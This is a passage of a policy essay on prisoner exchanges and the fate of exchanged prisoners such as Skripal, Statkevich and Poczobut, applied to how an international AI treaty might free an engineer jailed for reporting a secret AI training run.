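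### Ukrainians, secret cases and deaths

About 35% of the defendants are Ukrainian citizens. The authorities often force people in occupied areas to take Russian passports and then try them for treason as Russians, according to The Insider. Ukrainians may get home through the exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, but a Russian engineer could not. One of these exchanges brought back 157 people on 5 February 2026, including "unlawfully convicted" prisoners, according to *В Україну 5 лютого повернулися з полону 157 громадян* (Захарова, 2026). Some of them may have had treason or espionage convictions, in which case the count of four is too low.

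Secrecy affects the counts of both convictions and exchanges. Courts withheld the names of 167 of the 203 people convicted in the third quarter of 2026, or 82%, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported. A person whose name never became public could be exchanged without outsiders noticing. First Department has probably missed some convictions too. The missing convictions probably outnumber the missing exchanges, because one government can keep a conviction secret by itself, while a secret exchange requires at least two governments to stay silent.

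Some prisoners die before any exchange. According to Meduza, three people convicted on these charges died in custody in 2025. Karelina is the only one known to have been released in an exchange that year.

### How long did the exchanged prisoners wait?

The table shows the time from arrest to release for the Helsinki monitors and for people accused of treason or of passing on secrets. It leaves out those freed in return for sanctions relief or on medical parole. Skripal's time is a minimum because it is counted from the end of the year he was convicted.

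| Prisoner | Holding state | Released | Time in custody | Job with access to secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Moyzhes | Russia | 2024 | 2 months | No |
| Alexandru Bălan | Romania, then Moldova | 2026 | 7 months | Yes |
| Ksenia Karelina | Russia | 2025 | About 1 year 2 months | No |
| Kevin Lik | Russia | 2024 | 1 year 5 months | No |
| Alexander Ginzburg | Soviet Union | 1979 | 2 years 2 months | No |
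| Vladimir Kara-Murza | Russia | 2024 | 2 years 3 months | No |
| Demuri Voronin | Russia | 2024 | 3 years 5 months | No |
| Aleksei Dressen | Estonia | 2015 | About 3 years 6 months | Yes |
| Sergei Skripal | Russia | 2010 | At least 3 years 6 months | Yes |
| Anatoly Shcharansky | Soviet Union | 1986 | 8 years 11 months | No |
| Alexander Zaporozhsky | Russia | 2010 | About 9 years | Yes |
| Yuri Orlov | Soviet Union | 1986 | 9 years 8 months | No |
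| Igor Sutyagin | Russia | 2010 | 10 years 8 months | No |
| Rolando Sarraff Trujillo | Cuba | 2014 | 19 years 1 month | Yes |

The average wait is about 5.4 years, and half of the group waited roughly three and a half years or less. Of the five with access to secrets, Dressen, who had spied for Russia, and Bălan, who was suspected of spying for Belarus, both left custody within four years. The other three, accused of working for the West, waited at least three and a half, nine and 19 years. An engineer who had sent files to a treaty body in the West would be closer to those three.

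The 5.4-year average covers only people who got out, so it does not predict how long a newly jailed engineer will wait. The table omits Ivan Safronov, the defence reporter left out of the Ankara exchange, and nearly everyone else convicted of treason in Russia since 2022, because their waits have not ended. The recent waits it does include are bound to be short, since someone arrested in 2023 cannot yet have waited ten years for an exchange.

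### What could a reporter expect?

Let *h* be the yearly chance of exchange, and suppose it stays the same throughout a sentence of *T* years. The probability that the prisoner is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Adding up these probabilities over the whole sentence gives the expected time served:

(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*.

A realistic value for *T* in Russia is 15. The median sentence in 2025 was 15 years, and the average in the first half of 2026 was 15 years and eight months.

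| Yearly chance *h* | Chance of exchange before the sentence ends | Expected time served |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 14.8 years |
| 0.5% | 7% | 14.5 years |
| 2% | 26% | 13.0 years |
| 5% | 53% | 10.6 years |
| 10% | 78% | 7.8 years |
| 20% | 95% | 4.8 years |

In the same model, waiting times can be a misleading guide to the chance of getting out. The few prisoners who get out when *h* is 0.5% have waited 7.4 years on average, compared with 5.7 years when *h* is 10%. These waits are not very different, but the chance of getting out is 11 times higher when *h* is 10%.

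The formula leaves out parole and early death. It also treats the chance of exchange as constant, although that chance probably rises as the prisoner's secrets age and when two governments prepare for a summit.

Suppose someone deciding whether to report puts their risk of arrest and conviction at 30%. Without any prospect of exchange, they face 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 expected years in prison. A 0.5% yearly chance of exchange reduces this by two months. A slightly safer way to send the message would do the same if it lowered the risk of being caught from 30% to about 29%. A 10% yearly chance of exchange reduces the expected time to 2.3 years, equivalent to lowering the risk of being caught to about 16%.

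People weigh a small chance of freedom differently, so no exact threshold makes the prospect worth considering. At 4.6% a year, a prisoner with a 15-year sentence has about an even chance of leaving early. Halving the expected time served would take an annual chance of about 10.6%. So *h* would probably need to be at least 5%, ten times the rate up to mid-2025, before it should affect a careful person's decision. A lower figure might be enough for somebody facing a life sentence. For a prisoner with 40 years left to live, a 2% annual chance would cut the expected time in prison from 40 years to about 28.

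A 10% chance of exchange each year would require both frequent exchanges and a good chance of being included in each one. Russia has exchanged people with treason convictions twice since the invasion, or about 0.4 times a year. At that pace, the engineer would need a one-in-four chance of being included each time. By the time of the Ankara exchange, Russian courts had convicted roughly 390 people since the invasion, and the exchange included three of them. Russia and the West could not offer everybody a 10% chance, because Russia would have to trade away about 150 people a year. Only a prisoner whom another government had singled out and kept asking for could have a chance near 10%.

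## What happens to people after they are exchanged?

People traded out of their own country usually cannot go home safely. Russia has opened new criminal cases against at least two of the prisoners it released in 2024. In 2018 its military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, whom Russia had pardoned and exchanged in 2010. Often nobody asks the prisoners beforehand whether they accept exile as a condition of release.

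### Forced exile in law

On paper, Russia cannot expel its own citizens, because Article 61 of its Constitution bars deporting them or extraditing them to another state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds Russia and Belarus, is less direct. Under Article 12(4), nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived of the right to enter his own country". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded in 1999 that the right to enter includes a right to remain, and that a state must not arbitrarily keep people out by expelling them. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so an engineer there could not rely on it.

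In July 2010 Amnesty International UK argued that Igor Sutyagin's exchange might amount to forcible exile, which international law prohibits, if he had accepted it under pressure. But a prisoner who learns of the deal just before the flight has no time to challenge it in court, and any later ruling would have to be enforced against the state that expelled them.

Ilya Yashin and Vladimir Kara-Murza both complained in Bonn, the day after the Ankara exchange, that they had been sent out of Russia against their will. In DW's *Released Russians say swap deal was a 'difficult dilemma'* (2024), Yashin said he had insisted from his first day in prison that he did not want to be on any exchange list. He called the exchange "my expulsion from Russia against my will" and said the first thing he wanted to do in Ankara was buy a ticket home.

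Yet Kara-Murza told the reporters he had been certain he would die in prison. Prison doctors had told him the year before that he had roughly a year and a half to live. If the governments had waited for his consent and he had refused, he might well be dead. Andrey Pivovarov, who was also there, said he had been given life again.

A refusal could also keep other people in prison, as the Russian generals warned Sutyagin in 2010. The evidence for this is weaker. Jerzy Pawłowski, the Polish fencing champion, chose to stay in Poland in 1985, and the exchange on the Glienicke Bridge went ahead without him. A Belarusian politician refused to leave at the last moment in 2025, and that deal also went ahead.

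### Mikalai Statkevich refused to leave

Mikola Statkevich had run against Alexander Lukashenko for president in 2010 and was serving 14 years for organising mass unrest. On 11 September 2025 Lukashenko pardoned him and 51 other prisoners as part of a deal that lifted US sanctions on the airline Belavia. Associated Press' *Belarusian politician Mikola Statkevich released from prison after stroke* (2026) reports that officials drove the group to the Lithuanian border. Statkevich called it a "forced deportation", pushed his way off the bus and stayed in the no-man's-land between the two countries for several hours before Belarusian police took him away.

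He went back to a penal colony even though he had just been pardoned, so in practice the pardon depended on his leaving. According to Amnesty International's *Belarus* (2026), the authorities held him incommunicado, and he had a stroke on 21 January 2026. His wife told AFP that he spent three weeks in intensive care in a prison hospital. Lukashenko released him that February, when he was 69 and could barely hold a conversation. He would have had better care in Lithuania, though he might still have fallen ill.

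Statkevich did get to live at home in Belarus, as he had asked. His refusal does not seem to have hurt anyone else, since the others on the bus went free and Belarus released another 123 prisoners that December in exchange for more sanctions relief.

Former political prisoners who stay in Belarus may be kept under supervision for up to ten years, according to EUAA, the EU's asylum agency. They may have to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., report regularly to the police and ask permission to leave their district. Breaking these rules is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

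### Andrzej Poczobut went back

Poczobut, the journalist at the centre of the April 2026 exchange, negotiated better terms. Officials had repeatedly offered to release him if he admitted guilt and asked for a pardon, but he had refused. Pozirk's *Pačobut returns to Belarus, testing Łukašenka’s limits on political exiles* reports that he agreed to leave only after officials promised not to stop him from coming back. Reform.news' *Poczobut Returns to Belarus* reports that he also received a Belarusian passport.

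He tested the promise on 8 September, against the advice of senior Polish police officials, and crossed the border without difficulty. He saw his father for the first time since his arrest in 2021, visited Minsk, met members of the banned Union of Poles and attended the opening of a Polish school, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Andrzej Poczobut już w Polsce* (2026). He returned to Poland a week later.

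But the authorities were watching Poczobut. Pozirk's *Pačobut plans to return to Belarus in December* (2026) reports that security officers came to his flat in Hrodna soon after he arrived, and a policeman with a video camera asked about his work and plans. He could not have a mobile phone because he was still on the state's lists of "extremists" and "terrorists". The Union of Poles had postponed its congress by six months for security reasons. Still, Poczobut said in October that he would move back permanently in December.

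Pozirk's analyst thinks Minsk let him in because it was an awkward time to arrest him. Pope Leo XIV had blessed him a few days earlier, and the US envoy John Coale was about to visit Belarus to negotiate the release of about 300 more prisoners. If the analyst is right, the promise held because Lukashenko still wanted something from Washington, and it may be less reliable once those talks end.

Poczobut could set conditions because Poland badly wanted him and he had shown he was willing to stay in prison. An unknown engineer would have less bargaining power, and would first have to know that somebody was negotiating. Yashin probably would have asked for a right of return, but he had no chance to.

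### Passports and legal status

Most people expelled from Belarus have fared worse than Poczobut. EUAA describes officers confiscating or destroying prisoners' papers before release. Fourteen of those sent to Lithuania in September 2025 and 18 of those sent to Ukraine that December arrived with no identity documents. One prisoner freed in March 2026 told the broadcaster RFI that officials had handed over only a school certificate.

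The Russians who landed in Germany in 2024 had similar trouble. Russian authorities had taken Yashin's ID when they arrested him, and he arrived with an invalid identity card, but he trusted the German government to sort it out. Kara-Murza's foreign passport had expired, so he entered Germany on an internal Russian document, according to The New Times. A year later he accused the Russian embassy in Washington of refusing to issue him a new passport. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza declared wanted in Russia* (2025) reports his view that Moscow was in effect stripping dissidents of their citizenship.

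Chancellor Scholz met the arrivals at the airport, and Germany first took them to a hospital for treatment. Kara-Murza also has British citizenship, so he can travel without Russian papers. Someone with only a Russian passport would need documents from the country that took them in. Sutyagin's six-month British visa gave him little security, since he turned out to need a home for years.

Asylum could fill the gap, because an exchange puts the engineer outside their own country, as the Refugee Convention requires. Recognised refugees lawfully staying in a country are normally entitled to a travel document from it. A sponsoring state could do better by granting residence before the flight, so the engineer would not have to spend months proving a danger the government already knew about.

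The conviction is harder to escape, since it can outlast a pardon, as Sutyagin's did.

### New charges after a pardon

Yashin was back on Russia's wanted list by 25 December 2024, less than five months after his release. He told the news site Mediazona that the authorities seemed to be opening a case quietly so they could arrest him at the airport if he returned, according to Meduza's *Politician Ilya Yashin, recently freed from prison, wanted again in Russia* (2024). The New Times reported that he was charged with evading the duties of a "foreign agent", a label that requires people to mark their posts and other publications.

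More serious cases followed in August 2025, when Russian lawmakers announced that Yashin, Kara-Murza and Alexei Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, would face terrorism and extremism charges for holding an anti-war rally in Berlin. The Moscow Times' *Freed in Prisoner Swap, Kara-Murza Again Declared Wanted by Russia* (2025) reports that Kara-Murza appeared on the wanted list on 13 October and that the authorities designated him and Yashin as terrorists later that day. The next day, the FSB announced a case against 23 members of the Anti-War Committee, a group of exiled government opponents that includes Kara-Murza. Amnesty International UK described the case as an escalation of attacks on activists in exile.

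None of these charges formally reverses the 2024 pardons. They mostly concern what the men did, or failed to do, after they left. A former prisoner who kept quiet might avoid new charges, but a treaty reporter could find that hard, because the monitoring body would want to ask about the files and other governments might want testimony. Article 275 still applies to Russian citizens abroad, so answering those questions could count as a second act of treason.

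### The attack on Sergei Skripal

Skripal, the former GRU colonel exchanged in 2010, settled in the English city of Salisbury under his own name. His wife died in 2012. His son and daughter lived with him for about two years. His daughter, Yulia, later went back to Russia but visited him. From about 2013, GRU officers were trying to get into her email.

A British public inquiry chaired by the former Supreme Court judge Anthony Hughes found that three GRU officers, using the names Petrov, Boshirov and Fedotov, flew to London on 2 March 2018. Petrov and Boshirov went to Salisbury the next day to look at Skripal's house. They returned on Sunday 4 March and, at about midday, put the nerve agent Novichok on the handle of his front door (Hughes, 2025, *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*).

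Novichok blocks an enzyme that the body needs to control its nerve signals. This slows the heart and can make the part of the brain that controls breathing fail. Skripal and his daughter, who was staying with him that weekend, had lunch in a restaurant and then collapsed in the city centre. They survived after long periods of unconsciousness. Nick Bailey, a police officer, was also poisoned. The two attackers flew home that evening.

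They had left behind a bottle of the poison, disguised as Nina Ricci perfume. A local man, Charlie Rowley, probably found it within a few days and eventually gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to Skripal or Russia. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, she put some on her wrists. She died on 8 July, aged 44.

Hughes concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack, because access to Novichok was probably tightly restricted and officers would not have risked an international crisis without approval from above. Skripal had also received a presidential pardon when he was released in the exchange, and Hughes thought it unlikely that anyone would privately overturn that decision. Hughes thought the attack was meant as a public show of Russian power as well as revenge. Russia has denied any involvement, according to The Irish Times' *Putin bears ‘moral responsibility’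 for Novichok death of UK woman, inquiry finds* (2025).

Twenty-eight countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats in response, according to 5 Essex's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). But Hughes found that Russia had been willing to accept that it would probably be blamed, so the next person exchanged cannot rely on the threat of a similar response for protection.

### Could Britain have protected him?

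The inquiry criticised the British authorities for doing too few regular written assessments of the risk to Skripal, but found that they had reasonably judged an assassination unlikely. His case differed from that of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who was murdered with poison in London in 2006. Litvinenko had fled Russia unpunished and campaigned loudly against Putin, while Skripal had served time before Russia chose to let him go.

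Skripal said in a written statement that he believed he had been offered protection, including a change of name, and had turned it down because he had a presidential pardon and wanted as normal a life as possible. He also refused security cameras, which he thought would make the house conspicuous. Hughes doubted that cameras would have deterred the attackers. Only a completely new identity would have protected him, and to keep it he would have had to cut himself off from his family and friends.

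He and his daughter did not give evidence in person at the inquiry's public hearings in late 2024, more than six years after the attack, because of fears for their safety.

### Did the attack break a rule?

Many people who know the intelligence world thought exchanged agents were safe. Prospect's *The Skripal assassination* describes an unwritten Cold War rule that nobody would go after agents who had been handed over, or their families. After the attack on Skripal, Alex Younger, then head of MI6, said British spies had to revise their assumptions about Moscow, according to Pulse Ghana's *The head of MI6 says Russia broke one of the prime rules*.

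Some Russians described a similar rule. Nikolai Kovalyov, a former head of the FSB, said in The Moscow Times (2018) that an agent's family had immunity, because otherwise there could be a blood feud. He also said that Russia had agreed to exchange Skripal after an evaluation found that he posed no threat. Kovalyov had a reason to say this, since such a rule made it easier to deny that Russia had attacked Skripal. British officials had the opposite motive of making the attack look as shocking as possible. The agreement between the two sides is still fairly good evidence that such an understanding existed.

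Being exchanged may have protected only people who really retired. Time suggested that Skripal could have made himself a target if he was using old sources to get new intelligence, but found no evidence that he was. Putin claimed in October 2018 that Skripal had kept cooperating with intelligence services after his release. Hughes accepted that Skripal would have been in more danger if Moscow believed this, whether or not it was true, but left open whether that belief explains the attack.

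That exception cannot excuse the poisoning of Yulia Skripal. Hughes found that the attackers knew she was staying at the house and must have realised that she might touch the door handle. So they broke the rule about families, even if Moscow thought her father had forfeited his own protection.

None of the other three men Russia released in 2010 or the 16 people freed through Ankara is publicly known to have suffered a comparable attack. Kara-Murza survived two suspected poisonings, in 2015 and 2017, but both happened before his imprisonment. One attempted murder among these 20 people is not enough to estimate the risk, but it shows that a pardon does not guarantee a former insider's safety.

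Like Skripal, an engineer jailed for reporting a treaty violation would have served time and been released by agreement. But if the engineer testified in public that their government was still hiding an AI project, Moscow might see them as an active opponent, as it had seen Litvinenko. Hughes thought Russia must have expected Britain and its allies to question Skripal at length after he arrived. Private questioning soon after release may therefore be less dangerous than years of public appearances, though it would put less pressure on the state that broke the treaty.

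### What could a treaty reporter negotiate beforehand?

A sponsoring state has the most power before it releases the prisoners it holds. It can insist on anything the other side can hand over at the airport, such as a valid passport, a signed copy of the pardon and a certificate of release. It can also ask for named relatives to be on the same flight, which would spare the family a long wait and make it harder to use them to find or threaten the engineer later. None of this requires trust, because officials can check the papers and count the passengers before the exchange goes ahead.

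The sponsor can arrange residence, medical care, an income and protection without asking the holding state. Protection is the difficult part, because a new identity that might keep the engineer safe would also end their career under their own name and most of their contact with people at home.

A promise about what the holding state will do later is much weaker. The state can agree not to bring new charges, not to hurt the engineer and to allow visits, and then break the agreement once it has its spies back. Poczobut's return suggests that holding back something the other government still wants would partly solve this. Lifting sanctions in stages would preserve that leverage better than a one-day swap, but only until the last stage.

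Negotiators probably cannot get the conviction overturned, because a government that admitted the engineer was innocent of treason would come close to admitting that it had broken the treaty. Yuri Orlov's conviction was not annulled until the Soviet system was collapsing.

Consent to an exchange is easier to settle early. Sutyagin had less than two hours to decide, and Kara-Murza had no warning. Before sending any files, an engineer could tell the monitoring body whether they would accept exile, which relatives should come with them and whether they would ever sign a confession.

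## What could an AI treaty do for a reporter who is already in prison?

An AI treaty could give inspectors a right to visit an imprisoned reporter, require the government to release the reporter on request, and withhold benefits until it does. The most detailed draft so far forbids governments to imprison whistleblowers and promises them asylum abroad, but it has no procedure for freeing a whistleblower who has been imprisoned.

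### What current proposals offer

That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than humans. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training any AI model that takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor members, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

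Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member government credible evidence of a violation, along with their relatives and close associates. Members must prevent retaliation, including criminal actions, restriction of movement and imprisonment. Mistreating a whistleblower is also a violation. In response, the council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as military strikes on AI facilities. Members must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit.

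Existing arms control offers reporters much less than the AI treaty would. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not protect an informant from their own government. But the AI treaty's travel documents would be no use to a reporter already in prison. Its ban on imprisonment implies that a government should release a jailed reporter, yet Article X sets no deadline, names nobody to request the release and gives no way to tell a reporter from an ordinary criminal. Another member could raise the case under Article XI, and the government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council would then have to decide whether the government had violated the treaty. It can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so China could block one on its own territory. If the council also needed consensus to find a violation,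 China could block a finding about its own prisoner.

Another provision could help put the reporter in prison in the first place. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer's report would therefore reach Chinese officials, and the draft does not settle which duty comes first. A shorter version of *Article X*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same protections but does not require unfiltered sharing. It also lets a majority of the council approve an inspection.

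Other researchers concentrate on getting the report out safely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that a state may watch its employees on video and tamper with their computers. They suggest requiring the state to send relevant staff regularly to a building the inspectors control, and making all visits the same length so that nobody can tell who talked. They list asylum as one possible incentive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also suggest asylum guarantees and think that governments could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to deal with covert projects and would extend asylum to their families.

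In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it and went to prison. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting and witness protection, and suggest special US visas for foreign informants. The sample is mostly American and consists of famous cases, so it is probably a poor guide to what a Russian or Chinese engineer would face.

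The whistleblower provisions in these five works include no way to free someone already in custody. Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of the works and Mauricio Baker co-wrote two, so the shared reliance on asylum reflects the thinking of a small group.

### Would an AI insider be harder to trade?

An AI insider would probably be harder to trade than most of the people governments have exchanged, mainly because the insider's secrets would be newer. An engineer arrested three weeks after sending a report would know far more that is still valuable than the two colonels Russia released in 2010. But inspectors could soon confirm that the project exists, and keeping the engineer in prison would then no longer hide that secret.

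If the engineer is a leading AI researcher, he or she could work on a rival's programme, so the holding state would be giving up a valuable worker as well as a witness. This problem hardly arose with the exchanged spies. The same skills might make another government keener to act as sponsor. Scher and colleagues note that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced technology. A treaty that bans frontier AI research should reduce the holding state's worry, because the receiving state could not lawfully put the engineer to work on it. But if the holding state is itself cheating, it will probably suspect that others are too, and so may still worry.

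A reporter is easier to catch when few people work in the field. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, and guesses that a ban would cut the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If there were 10,000 researchers and their numbers fell in proportion, 100 to 1,000 would remain, spread across all the hidden projects in the world. A security service investigating a leak might have only a few dozen suspects. AI systems may also take over much of the research, leaving even fewer people who know about it.

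Yet a small field also makes it harder for someone to disappear unnoticed. The draft agreement would let officials interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Russian courts seldom name the prisoner in treason cases, but if inspectors had a list of researchers, they could find out who was missing without waiting for a court to do so.

The holding state would almost certainly deny the violation and call the engineer a spy. The denial gives it a reason to keep the engineer in prison, since a free witness could contradict it in public. But the government also has to explain how somebody can betray the secrets of a project it says does not exist. Russia faced the same difficulty in the 1990s when it prosecuted the chemist Vil Mirzayanov.

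### Vil Mirzayanov, freed without a trade

Mirzayanov had worked for 25 years at a military chemical institute in Moscow and run its counterintelligence department. In September 1992 he and another scientist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that Russia had tested an extremely powerful binary chemical weapon, which makes its poison by mixing two less dangerous substances. Russian chemists called it Novichok, the name of the nerve agent later used against Skripal. Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons.

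Whether he reported a treaty violation is debatable. Higgins (1994), in *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow*, wrote that the research would contradict pledges by Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin but would not violate international agreements. But the US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, called it contrary to a treaty obligation and thought it strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about it, according to an article by David Wise reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (1994). Higgins was probably right legally, since the convention did not take effect until 1997.

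The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992. According to the biographical entry *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, he was charged with disclosing state secrets, which is less serious than treason. He got out of Lefortovo prison after 11 days, but the investigation continued. Chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when he was arrested. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them more than five months later, in a top-secret order dated 30 March 1993.

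Mirzayanov refused to take part when his closed trial began in January 1994, and he went back to jail. He got out on 22 February, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 11 March. He spent about 40 days in custody altogether, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*.

Wise gave Western pressure much of the credit. Will Englund, an American reporter whom investigators had questioned about the case, recalls that the United States and Germany were pressing Moscow and that the government was desperate for an excuse to drop the case. It found one when Andrei Mironov, a human rights activist who had signed the record of Englund's questioning, declared the record inaccurate. The prosecution had also made the government's denials less believable. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that unless the authorities dropped the case, people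 would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth (quoted in *Post Soviet Sakharovs*, 2016).

No government is known to have given up a prisoner for Mirzayanov. He left jail minutes after Washington announced the arrest of an alleged Russian mole, which led to speculation about a link, but Higgins reported that Mirzayanov saw none.

Mirzayanov fared much better than Igor Sutyagin, but his legal troubles continued after his release. A district court awarded him 30 million roubles, about $15,000, in compensation, but a higher court overturned the award a month later. Times Higher Education reported that his old institute then sued him for the same amount. He moved to the United States in 1995 and applied for residence under the law for former Soviet scientists.

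Mirzayanov's release owed a lot to the timing and to his decision to go to a newspaper. Russia wanted good relations with the West in 1994, and its prosecutor general seemed eager to get rid of an embarrassing case. Because Mirzayanov had published his claims, he had well-known supporters, and imprisoning him could not keep the claims secret. An engineer who wrote confidentially to a monitoring body would have no such publicity, and Russia now has much less reason to please Washington or Berlin. A treaty could replace some of the pressure to release a prisoner if the government valued the treaty's benefits.

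### A duty to release and a right to visit

None of the five AI proposals contains the clauses that follow, although the draft agreement has some of their parts. We can test them all with one invented case. Suppose the engineer reports a secret training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in the draft. Forty people know about the run. Three weeks later the security service arrests the engineer for treason. The government denies the run happened, but it buys most of its AI chips from other members of the treaty and wants to keep doing so.

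The most direct clause would require the government to release the prisoner within, say, 30 days of the monitoring body certifying that they had made a protected report. The body should certify only that the prisoner acted in good faith, which is already the test in Article X, and not that the report was true. The government could then comply without admitting anything about the training run. The treaty should also let the government choose the legal form of release, because China has preferred medical parole to open trades.

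Release would have to include permission to go abroad. In 1995 Leonid Paperno, who led a group for Russians refused permission to leave on secrecy grounds, estimated that fewer than 300 people could not emigrate but as many as 8,000 could not travel abroad at all (*Passport Denied*, The Christian Science Monitor).

In the invented case, the government would probably reply that the engineer is really in prison for fraud. The treaty could treat any arrest after a certified report as retaliation unless the government proves otherwise, but it would have no police force to free the engineer. In May 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release 24 captured Ukrainian sailors immediately, but they did not come home until that September, in a prisoner exchange.

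A right for inspectors to visit prisoners would be easier for a government to accept. Before Mirzayanov's trial, the US State Department asked Russia several times to admit international observers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. Russia still held the trial behind closed doors. A treaty could turn such a request into a right. Inspectors could check the engineer's health and ask the engineer in private about accepting exile and which relatives should come too.

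This clause would work best with the regular staff visits that Baker and colleagues propose. If the engineer came to the inspectors' building in March but not in April, the inspectors would know whom to ask about. The government might say that the engineer was ill or had changed jobs, but that explanation would become harder to maintain each month. Visits would make it difficult to hold a reporter in secret, but they would not free anybody.

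### Exile in a third country

Sending the engineer to a neutral country would deal with the problem of fresh secrets. The host would keep the engineer away from foreign AI laboratories for perhaps two years, and the monitoring body would ask only about the violation. In a rough precedent from 2014, the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. The five went to Qatar, which agreed not to let them travel abroad for a year. Under an AI treaty, officials could keep checking where the engineer worked after the two years.

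This clause might be the most likely to persuade the government in the invented case, because the government's rivals would gain neither a new researcher nor much technical knowledge. The engineer would face two more years of restrictions after doing nothing wrong, so the clause should require their consent. Custody abroad would be harder to justify, because a neutral country would need a legal ground for locking up someone it considers innocent, and it might not find one.

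### Suspending benefits until release

Members could also withhold benefits from a government that keeps a reporter in prison. The draft agreement lets the council call for sanctions or require a state to give up AI hardware, but it does not link either penalty to a prisoner's release. The United States tried something similar with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to easier emigration for Soviet Jews. But Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and fewer Jews left that year than in either of the previous two.

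An AI treaty might work better if everyone knew the penalty beforehand and it began automatically, since the government's allies could use a vote to block it. In the invented case, other members would stop selling AI chips to the government on the thirty-first day and resume as soon as the engineer was free. In the bargaining model, keeping an engineer with a fresh secret was worth 65 points. If the government lost 5 points a month without the chips, it would do better to release the engineer at once than to endure a suspension of more than 13 months. It would hold out if it expected the sellers, who are also losing money, to give up sooner.

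Suspending chip shipments has an advantage over trading prisoners or lifting unrelated sanctions. When shipments resume, the government is no better off than it was before the arrest, so it has no reason to arrest another engineer.

### A sponsoring state named in advance

No government has a duty to seek the release of a reporter who has no foreign passport. A treaty could give that duty to a member state, which would speak for all reporters from a particular country, much as Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. Assigning sponsors by country would be safer than letting each reporter choose one, because a prosecutor could present the reporter's choice as proof of loyalty to a foreign power.

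If Switzerland were the sponsor in the invented case, its officials could start work on the day of the arrest and offer the family a home, but Switzerland may not have any prisoner the holding state wants. It would then have to persuade a larger country to supply one, as the United States persuaded Germany to release Vadim Krasikov. The treaty could oblige other members to consider such a request, but they would be unlikely to promise in advance to grant it, since they could not know whether it would mean releasing a hacker or a murderer. The United States would have more to offer as a sponsor, but its involvement would make the engineer look more like an American spy.

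### If the state leaves the treaty

A government could try to escape these duties by leaving the treaty. Under the draft agreement, it would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that year removing or disabling its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. Negotiators could add the release of imprisoned reporters to the conditions for an orderly withdrawal, and specify that the duty to release anyone who reported while the state was a member continues after it leaves. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves some obligations that arose before a withdrawal, but an explicit clause would leave less room for argument.

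In the invented case, the year of notice before withdrawal would probably be the engineer's best chance, because the government would still want the other members to accept its departure peacefully. After that, the inspectors would lose their right to visit. Suspending chip sales would achieve little, since the draft already forbids members to supply AI chips to outsiders without special approval. Members could still take Protective Actions against the former member, but only to stop dangerous AI development, not to free prisoners. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so the threat of penalties may not be enough to keep a determined government in the treaty.

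The sponsor could keep asking for the prisoner's release, but with no more power than a government has today. But a state that left the treaty to develop advanced AI openly might care less about holding an engineer for revealing that it had already started.

### Does asking for a prisoner confirm who the source was?

A request from the monitoring body can confirm that a prisoner was the source if it names only one person. Suppose eight of the 40 people who knew about the training run had seen the leaked file, and the security service arrested one of them, an engineer, on little more than a guess. If nothing else distinguishes the eight, the service has a one-in-eight chance of holding the right person. A request for that engineer by name would make the service almost certain that it does. American officials may have worried about this in the case of Sergei Mikhailov, the FSB officer whom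 they did not get out in 2024.

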